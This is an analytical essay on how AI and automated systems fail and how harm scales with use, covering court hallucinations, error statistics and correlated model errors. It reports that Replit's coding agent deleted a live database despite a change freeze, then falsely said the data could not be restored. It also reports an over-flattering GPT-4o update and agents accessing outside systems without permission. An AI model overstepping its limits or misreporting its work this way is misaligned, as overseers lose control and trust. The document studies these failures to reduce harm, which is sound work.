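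The chatbot's error probably wasn't a hallucination, though commentators often cite it as one. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, but a spokesperson later said that the airline had developed it before generative AI was available, according to National Magazine, a Canadian legal publication. The law firm McMillan suggests in *A Word of Caution* that the chatbot may have matched keywords to scripted answers, one of which was wrong or out of date. If so, it was a narrow system following fixed rules.

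However, Rivers's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, so it would apply equally to a language model. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but a company would struggle to explain why customers should trust its language model less than its web pages. The company would also find a language model's errors harder to correct, because the model may answer one customer correctly and the next incorrectly, while a faulty script gives every customer the same wrong answer until somebody edits it.

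### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of its fee for an A$440,000 report. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog that the report contained several errors and that the firm had admitted using generative AI to help produce it. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had commissioned the report to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations.

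Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report cited works that did not exist. The report also attributed an invented quotation to the judge in *Amato*, the case in which the government had conceded that Robodebt's averaging could not establish a debt. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a GPT-4o model.

Deloitte should have checked the report's references before delivering it, and the department could have checked them before publishing it. An outsider who knew the field caught the errors, much as Avianca's lawyers had. Deloitte's refund covered part of the cost, and taxpayers paid the rest.

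The department said the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. That could well be true, since a review of this kind also draws on an examination of the system itself. But references are meant to let readers judge the argument for themselves, and readers who relied on the false ones could not.

### Replit's agent and the live database

In each of these cases, a person had to act on the false text before it did any harm. An AI agent can run commands, send messages or change files itself, sometimes with little human review between steps.

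In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about the project on X. He had declared a freeze, which barred the agent from making further changes without his permission. The agent still ran a command that deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies.

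The agent made the situation worse by telling Lemkin that the deleted data could not be restored. When he tried the restore function, it worked. Earlier in the project, the agent had filled a database with fictional people, although he had told it not to invent data. The weakness that produced the fictitious *Varghese* case had now appeared in a programming task, including in false statements about the system Lemkin was trying to repair.

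When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent's reply included the claim that it had panicked. Many news reports repeated this, but it is poor evidence of the cause, because the model generated that explanation in the same way as its false statement about the backup.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a better way to look for causes, dividing them into system factors, such as training and the developer's standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the task and available tools; and errors in how the agent interprets information, makes decisions or acts. The paper mentions another agent that had remote access to a user's computer and changed the computer's settings until it no longer worked.

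The clearest factor in the Replit case is the context in which the agent worked. It had access to the live database while it was still building and testing the application. At Citigroup, the trader could dismiss hundreds of warnings but could not get past a hard block. Lemkin's freeze was more like a warning, because it was only a written instruction and nothing in the software prevented the agent from running the command.

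Replit was in the best position to prevent this. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan changes without making them. These measures limit the damage even if the model is still just as likely to run the wrong command.

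The public account of the case comes mainly from Lemkin's posts and Masad's replies. Ezell and colleagues note that existing incident databases usually lack the evidence needed to find a cause, such as an agent's activity logs and the reasoning it wrote before acting. The NTSB could reconstruct Uber's crash to a fraction of a second because it had the car's logs.

### How often models now make things up

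Since 2023, researchers have measured how often chatbots invent references, and the rate has fallen considerably. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) asked two versions of ChatGPT to write short reviews of academic research. The older model, GPT-3.5, invented 55 per cent of its references, and GPT-4 invented 18 per cent. By 2025, Volk and colleagues found a rate of 0.6 per cent when they asked ChatGPT about scientific topics with broad consensus.

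Part of this improvement comes from the choice of topics. Training text covers well-established science much more thoroughly than it covers an obscure point of law. Even if only 0.6 per cent of references were invented, a report with 100 references would have about a 45 per cent chance of containing at least one, assuming the errors were independent.

AI legal research tools look up real documents before they answer, which should reduce hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues (2025) still found them in 17 to 33 per cent of answers, according to UNC Law Library. Their count included invented cases, errors about the law, and citations of real cases that did not support the answer. They tested tools from 2024, so current rates may be much lower. In April 2026, in a case involving a lawyer who had used Westlaw's AI tool, a federal appeals court warned that the risk of errors remains even with products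 from trusted legal publishers, as Vaquill reports.

In August 2025, OpenAI described its own GPT-5 model as "significantly less likely to hallucinate" than earlier models. *New sources of inaccuracy* adds that performance remained uneven across tasks.

The newest tests of legal writing look for subtler mistakes. Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, found that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes these results but gives no rates. Hicks works for the Free Law Project, a non-profit whose software can compare every citation in a brief with a collection of more than 18 million.

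Such software makes invented cases fairly easy to catch, but it can't check whether a real case supports the argument or whether a concession was wise. As obvious errors become rarer, a larger share of the remaining ones will take a knowledgeable reader to catch. Lawyers who have seen many correct citations in a row may also become complacent, as people supervising automated cars did, and read less carefully.

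### Why more cases do not mean a higher failure rate

If the models have improved, something else must explain the growth of Charlotin's database. Use may have grown faster than the failure rate fell, as apparently happened with chatbot conversations about self-harm, and courts may also have become better at spotting invented cases. The hypothetical example below combines both explanations.

| | First year | Third year |
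|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Share that cite an invented case | 5% | 1% |
| Filings that cite an invented case | 500 | 2,000 |
| Share of those that reach the database | 10% | 20% |
| Cases in the database | 50 | 400 |

The database grows eightfold although each filing is only a fifth as likely to contain an invented case. Despite this improvement, courts have more work because they receive four times as many bad filings.

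The actual figures for the first and fourth rows are unknown. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the database misses many failures: courts and opponents don't notice every hallucination, judges don't mention every one they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find. These gaps may be shrinking, because judges now know what to look for and both main legal databases attach notices to decisions that discuss suspected hallucinations.

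eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the rise, and asks why nobody has found a large number of additional cases from 2023 and 2024. But a false citation usually comes to light while the dispute is still going on. If an opponent and a judge both missed one in 2023, there is seldom any reason for a court to reopen the file and write a decision about it. Few newly discovered old cases is what one would expect even if detection had improved a great deal.

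More users cannot account for all of the growth either. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law students on summer placements said they used AI at work, up by a fifth from 80 per cent a year earlier. American entries involving lawyers rose from 207 in all of 2025 to 361 by 10 October 2026, more than double the previous year's pace. Unless detection improved sharply, either lawyers must be using AI for many more documents each, or the newer users must be less careful. The survey covers only students, who rarely sign court filings, so it can't show which explanation is right.

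### Failures that narrow systems did not have

Many of the recent failures have close precedents. A brief that needlessly concedes a point looks like ordinary legal writing, just as Robodebt's false debts looked like real ones until somebody compared them with payslips. The lawyer who asked Claude to repair its own quotations trusted the faulty system to correct itself. Excessive access also has a precedent in Knight's router, which had no effective limit on the number of orders it could send.

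With a general-purpose model, one change can also affect unrelated jobs. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem together. A month later, a change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok was meant to produce a particular answer on one political topic, but it led Grok to raise that topic in unrelated conversations. A faulty Waymo update also reaches the whole fleet, but it affects only driving, so engineers know which task to test.

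In 2026 several AI laboratories reported that their agents had accessed outside systems without permission. None of the narrow systems did this. Knight's router lost the firm a large sum through connections set up for trading, and Uber's software could only steer, accelerate and brake. Their engineers could have listed in advance everything the software could affect, even if they failed to foresee how badly it would go wrong. Such a list is much harder to make for an agent that can write and run its own programs, because what it can affect also depends on the security of the systems around it.

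## How harm grows with the number of uses, the range of tasks and the stakes

The failures in cars, markets, benefit offices, hospitals and courts had different technical causes, but in each case the total harm depended on how often people used the system, how often it failed, how much damage each failure did and how long the fault lasted.

| Case | Exposure | Type of fault | Time to detection | Could anyone undo the harm? | Who bore it |
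|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber in Tempe | About 50,000 laps of one route | Poor prediction, inattentive operator | Until the fatal crash | No | A pedestrian |
| Tesla's Autopilot | About 2 million cars | Weak checks on drivers' attention | Fatal crash in 2016, recall in 2023 | Not the deaths | Drivers and other road users |
| Cruise | More than 5 million miles | Wrong response after a collision | Up to two years | Not fully | A pedestrian |
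| Waymo and school buses | More than 100 million miles | Conflicting rules in the software | Weeks or months | No injuries reported | Children, who faced the risk |
| Knight Capital | 212 customer orders | Old code on one server, no automatic stop | Minutes, then 45 minutes in all to stop | Hardly | Mostly the firm |
| Citigroup | One order | Typing error, no limit on the total | Under 14 minutes | Not fully | The bank and some investors |
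| Flash crash | One order for 75,000 contracts | Programs reacting to one another | Minutes | Partly, by cancelling trades | Investors who sold cheaply |
| Michigan | 53,633 cases flagged as fraud | Missing data and no human check | Almost two years | Partly, by refunds | People who had claimed benefits |
| Robodebt | About 433,000 people | Averaging chosen by officials | Four months, then almost three years to stop | Partly, by refunds | People who had claimed benefits |
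| Dutch childcare benefits | Nearly 93,000 selected applications | Biased scores and a harsh law | More than six years | Partly, by compensation | Parents and children |
| Epic's sepsis alarm | Hundreds of hospitals | Scores that relied on doctors' own orders | About three years | Not a missed case | Possibly patients |
| Invented court citations | Unknown | Plausible text with no source | Two weeks in *Mata v. Avianca* | Usually | Clients, opponents and courts |

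Exposure is measured in different units here (laps, cars, orders and people), so we can't rank these systems by failure rate. Detection times are easier to compare. The two trading firms stopped their faults within an hour, while the benefit offices took years. Whose money was at stake may partly explain the difference, but trading is also much faster than benefit administration, so we can't tell from these cases how much the operators' motives mattered.

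### Adding up expected harm

Expected harm is the average harm to expect over many repetitions. For a system that does several tasks, it is

expected harm = Σ (uses × failure rate × consequence),

where Σ means that the products for all the tasks are added together. In this invented example, a hospital uses one language model for two jobs.

| Task | Uses a year | Failure rate | Cost of one failure | Expected harm |
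|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment letters | 100,000 | 1 in 100 | $5 | $5,000 |
| Questions about drug doses | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The model fails about 1,000 times a year on the letters and about once on the dose questions, yet the dose questions account for more than 99 per cent of the expected harm. Its overall failure rate of about 1 per cent is close to its rate on the letters but is almost no guide to the danger. Each new task adds another row of expected harm to the table, even if the model stays the same.

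The harm from a fault that appears after an update depends on how many times the model is used before somebody stops the fault. Suppose an update makes the model get one dose question in 50 wrong. The hospital asks about 19 such questions a week, so a fault that lasts a week causes an expected 0.4 wrong answers, or about $400,000 of harm. If the fault lasts a year, it causes an expected 20 wrong answers, or about $20 million of harm. Finding a fault quickly can therefore reduce harm as much as making it rarer.

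### Rare failures and many uses

Even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a failure becomes likely if a system is used enough times. If the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. This is about 63 per cent for 10,000 uses and about 95 per cent for 30,000.

If a system fails once in every 10,000 uses, someone who uses it ten times a day can expect about one failure every three years. A company with 10,000 employees who use it equally often can expect ten failures a day. About 9,990 of those employees will see no failure on a given day, so most of them can have a good experience with the system even though accidents happen daily.

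### When one fault affects every use

If a system is used a million times and each use has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the average number of failures is one, whether or not the uses share a fault. A shared fault changes the spread around that average, which statisticians measure with the *standard deviation*.

If each of a million uses has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the spread in the number of failures depends on whether the failures are independent. If they are, the standard deviation is about 1, and most sets of a million uses contain between zero and two failures. At the other extreme, if one shared fault makes either every use fail or none, there is a one-in-a-million chance of a million failures, and the standard deviation is about 1,000.

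Most real systems lie somewhere between these extremes. For *N* uses with failure rate *p*, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

*Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two uses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. With a million uses, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 100.

A system with one shared fault will almost always have a perfect record until it fails completely, so its past performance is a poor guide to its future performance. Many failures at once can also do more harm than the same number spread over several years. A hospital that can treat one patient after a wrong dose may be unable to treat a thousand on the same day. Knight Capital's trades moved prices against the firm partly because it made so many in so short a time.

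### What a clean test record can prove

A system that passes *n* independent tests without a failure may still have a failure rate above zero. A common upper limit for that rate is the value *p* at which a system would pass all *n* tests only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300,000 tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit is about 1 in 100,000.

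This works for one task if the tests resemble real use. If the developer spreads the 300,000 tests over 100 unrelated tasks, each task gets 3,000, which supports an upper limit of only 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate. If every task failed that often, the developer would have expected about 300 failures, so the tasks can't all be that bad. But any one of them could be, and the clean record doesn't identify which. If the tasks draw on the same abilities, tests of one provide some evidence about the others, but someone first has to establish that they do.

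Such proof can be demanding even for a single task, such as driving. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. In 2013, the American rate was 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

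Because a real fleet will probably have some fatal crashes, Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure the death rate to within 20 per cent. That takes about 96 deaths. At the human rate, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles over 400 years, and safer cars would have to drive even further. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show a rate no higher than that of human drivers.

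Waymo's fleet is far larger than the one in this example and had driven 200 million miles by February 2026. But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies and the miles are relevant to the software now in use. After a major update, the developer has to show that the earlier miles are still relevant.

### Normal accidents

These calculations start from a known failure rate. But in some accidents, several small failures combine in a way that nobody predicted, so the rate is unknown. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied such accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which resulted from four separate failures.

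In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that have both *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect each other in ways the operators can't foresee or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that there is little slack between the parts, so trouble in one spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, though they can still be rare. He recommended abandoning the most dangerous of these systems, scaling them back sharply, or redesigning them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

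The flash crash is the closest match among the cases. Futures, shares and automatic trading programs affected one another within seconds, and investigators needed months to explain how. Knight Capital's router was also tightly coupled to the market, but its original fault was simple.

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018) argues that AI may be even more prone to "normal accidents" than nuclear power or aviation. Many AI systems are opaque, and those in markets or on battlefields act faster than people can intervene. Opacity also makes it hard to recognise a near miss and learn from it. Developers have goals besides safety, such as meeting a deadline, and competition makes these pressures worse. Safety devices can add to the danger, because each one is another part that may fail or react unexpectedly.

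Maas allows for two exceptions. Slow decisions, such as those in criminal sentencing, give people time to notice errors. In fields such as transport and healthcare, everyone has an interest in safety, which could encourage companies to share what they learn. The Robodebt and Cruise cases give less reason for optimism. Officials had years to act on Robodebt's errors but were slow to do so, and Cruise gave a federal regulator a false account of a crash.

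*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) turns the theory into a checklist, with four conditions that determine whether people can intervene in time. The table applies these conditions to two of the cases.

| Condition | Knight Capital | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Time between the system's output and the harm | Less than a second | Often weeks |
| How visible the problem is | Staff saw the positions but not their source | Complaints and tribunal decisions described it |
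| How closely people watch | Staff noticed within minutes | Software had replaced most of the officers' checks |
| How easily people can correct it | Possible, but with no procedure | Officials could have stopped the letters |

Robodebt did better on three of the four conditions but went on for more than three years. The checklist assumes that people who can stop a harmful system will want to, but Australian officials had reasons to keep Robodebt running.

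### The reply from high reliability theory

Other researchers asked why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises their studies of aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and power grids. These *high reliability organisations* study near misses and look harder for flaws when nothing has gone wrong for a while. They value disagreement about what an unusual event means. A few people always track what the whole system is doing, teams practise dealing with surprises, and anyone can halt operations.

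In normal accident theory, tight coupling requires central control, while complexity requires people on the spot to decide for themselves. Perrow thought an organisation couldn't do both. According to high reliability theory, it can if operators decide for themselves but share the same training and priorities.

Dietterich concludes that nobody should use AI in a high-risk setting where the people around it can't work this way. He describes 15 trials of face recognition by the South Wales police, in which the software found 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of its alarms were false. Officers at a public event could check each alarm carefully, but he objects to putting the same software in body cameras because an officer facing someone believed to be armed could not do so.

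The two theories may describe the same organisation at different times. Williams and Yampolskiy report that Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile them through *practical drift*, in which staff gradually depart from written procedures because shortcuts save time and nothing goes wrong. The organisation remains reliable until an emergency requires its parts to work closely together again, and they no longer can. Shrivastava and colleagues also point out that an inevitable accident doesn't matter in practice if the system would be retired before it happened.

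In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) see signs of such drift among AI developers and compare them with the organisations behind the *Challenger* space shuttle, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX. They warn that an organisation can complete every safety process and still cause a disaster. Knight Capital's staff did conclude that its market controls complied with the new rule. However, three disasters chosen in hindsight can't show how often such drift leads to disaster.

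### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Maas suggests varying the designs of connected AI systems, and Dietterich recommends building each system from several different models. Both proposals rely on the models failing on different occasions. Suppose three models each answer 10 per cent of questions wrongly, and a user takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong at most 2.8 per cent of the time. If half of each model's errors come from questions that all three get wrong in the same way, this figure rises to about 5.8 per cent. If they share every error, it is 10 per cent, the same as for a single model.

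*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. If this pattern holds, the models people most want to use are also the most likely to make the same mistakes.

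Even independent models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by estimating how strongly each question drew other models to the same mistake. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, some excess agreement remained. It was about half as large between models whose writing had the fewest patterns in common as between those whose writing had the most. Using models that really differ therefore helps reduce shared mistakes, but models from different companies don't necessarily differ in this way.

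How much models agree also depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74, above the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between models from those two families across 62 other tasks, although most of the models it tested agreed closely. A hospital that found that two models were independent on one task would have to check again before relying on them for another.

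A majority vote among several models can be less accurate than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

The idea of combining independent versions of software is much older than language models. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same missile-defence program separately, and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if the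 failures were independent. Many shared errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions, which every agent had received.

Voting still helped a great deal. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About two-thirds of the groups had no failures. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Combining five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88 to 91 per cent, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the gain was less than a third of what independent failures would have given.

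Shared errors can also concentrate harm on the same people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises theoretical work showing that a scoring rule can look best to each organisation and still leave society worse off if they all adopt it. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 per cent if the employers had ranked them at random. Employers who judged accurately would also reject some of the same weak applicants, so shared errors explain only part of this difference.

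These experiments used exam questions, forecasts, short programs and simulated hiring, so they don't measure how often real accidents would coincide. But they show that it is unsafe to estimate the chance that two models will both fail by multiplying their failure rates.

### The two claims of 2016

The first claim from 2016 is that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it. This holds if the failure rate stays above some fixed level, however small, and use continues forever, because the chance of at least one failure then approaches 100 per cent.

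Real systems don't always meet those conditions. Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance of failing in its first year, and its engineers halve that chance each year after that. The yearly chances add up to 2 per cent, so the system will probably never fail, however long people use it. People stop using other systems before they fail.

The claim is also almost impossible to disprove, because anyone can reply that a system without failures needs more time. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker write, "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." Since the claim doesn't specify how often a system will fail or how much harm will result, it applies equally to a joke generator and a driverless car. It is still useful advice to designers, who should plan for failure even when tests have found none. For example, a cap on Knight Capital's positions would have limited its loss even if nobody had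 foreseen the fault.

The second claim, that a general system will have all the failures of narrow systems plus new ones, may be wrong, because a general system can do the same tasks without containing the same programs. Uber's software failed partly because it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. A general model that learned to drive in another way might never do that.

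Suppose a narrow translation program gets 50 of 1,000 sentences wrong, and a general model gets 10 of the same sentences wrong. If the narrow program translated four of those ten correctly, the general model has avoided 44 of the old failures and added four new ones. A general system that does a task better than a narrow one therefore can't have inherited all of the narrow system's failures.

The claim is more accurate for a general system that uses narrow ones as tools. A model helping a hospital inherits the sepsis alarm's errors if it treats the alarm's score as fact and can't check it.

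The other half of the claim, that combining tasks creates new failures, has better support. Suppose an assistant summarises a lease for a tenant who asked about the rent, and sensibly leaves out a ban on pets. If the tenant later asks about getting a dog and the assistant checks only its own summary, it may say that the lease allows one. The error comes from reusing a summary that was adequate for the question about rent. The programs in the flash crash also did what their owners had asked, although they belonged to many firms rather than to one general system.

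The number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of tasks. Ten tasks form 45 pairs, and 100 tasks form 4,950. If the developer divided those 300,000 clean tests among the 4,950 pairs, each pair would get about 60 tests, enough to rule out only failure rates above about 5 per cent. This exaggerates the problem, because the tasks in most pairs will never interact, but someone still has to work out which ones do.

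Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also predict that failures will become more frequent and severe in proportion to AI's capability. Greater capability usually lowers the failure rate on a given task, but it also encourages people to use the system more often and for more important work. Total harm rises only if the number of uses and the harm from each failure together grow faster than the failure rate falls. The cases can't show whether total harm will rise or fall in the long run, and they provide no evidence about failures that would threaten human existence.

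### Selection bias and human error

A list of accidents can't give a failure rate, because it leaves out the systems that worked well, but it can show how an accident happens. A single case is enough to show that an order router without an automatic stop can lose hundreds of millions of dollars.

Patterns across the cases are less reliable, because some failures are more likely to become public than others. A firm may never disclose that it has been slowly losing its own money, but a government that slowly takes money from other people may face a public inquiry. Firms could therefore seem better than governments at finding faults even if both were equally slow.

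The harm from a machine should also be compared with the harm from the people it would replace, since judging it against perfection is unfair. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol was a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes and distraction in 10 per cent, and that a driverless car is never drunk or distracted. Waymo's cars do well in this comparison on the available figures.

Automation can also lead an organisation to make a decision more often. Suppose that officers review 20,000 benefit claims a year and get 5 per cent wrong, which is 1,000 errors. Software that gets 2 per cent wrong is more accurate, but if the office uses it to review 400,000 claims a year, it will make 8,000 errors. The extra reviews may also recover more money or help more people, and a fair comparison has to count those benefits.

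People's mistakes aren't fully independent either, as the 27 programmers showed. Dutch officials who applied the same harsh law made many of the same decisions. But one software update can make a whole fleet of cars start ignoring school buses overnight, which doesn't happen with human drivers, so average error rates alone understate the difference between a workforce and a fleet.

### Does wide use speed up correction?

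More use also reveals faults sooner. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) considers releasing driverless cars before they are as safe as an average driver. Early release might help the cars improve faster and save more lives overall, but a public backlash after an early crash could end the industry.

Whether wider use reduces total harm depends on what happens after someone finds the fault. Suppose one use in 1,000 fails, people report one failure in ten, and the company recognises the problem after five reports. That will take about 50 failures, however many people use the system. If the company then takes 30 days to repair the fault and leaves the system running, the totals are as follows:

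| Uses a day | Days until the company recognises the fault | Failures before then | Failures during the repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| 100,000 | Half a day | 50 | 3,000 | 3,050 |

The fault shows up a hundred times as fast in the busier system, but that system does far more damage during the repair. If the company can switch it off within an hour, only about four more failures occur, and the total falls to 54. The objection is therefore strongest for systems that someone can stop immediately and repair properly. Waymo can update its whole fleet within days, but its cars kept passing school buses after an update meant to prevent this.

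Slow adoption would also limit the damage, because fewer people would be using a faulty system while it was being fixed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will take decades to transform the economy and that people and organisations will mostly remain in control. That may be right for the economy as a whole, but a single organisation can deploy a system widely much faster, as the Australian government did with Robodebt.
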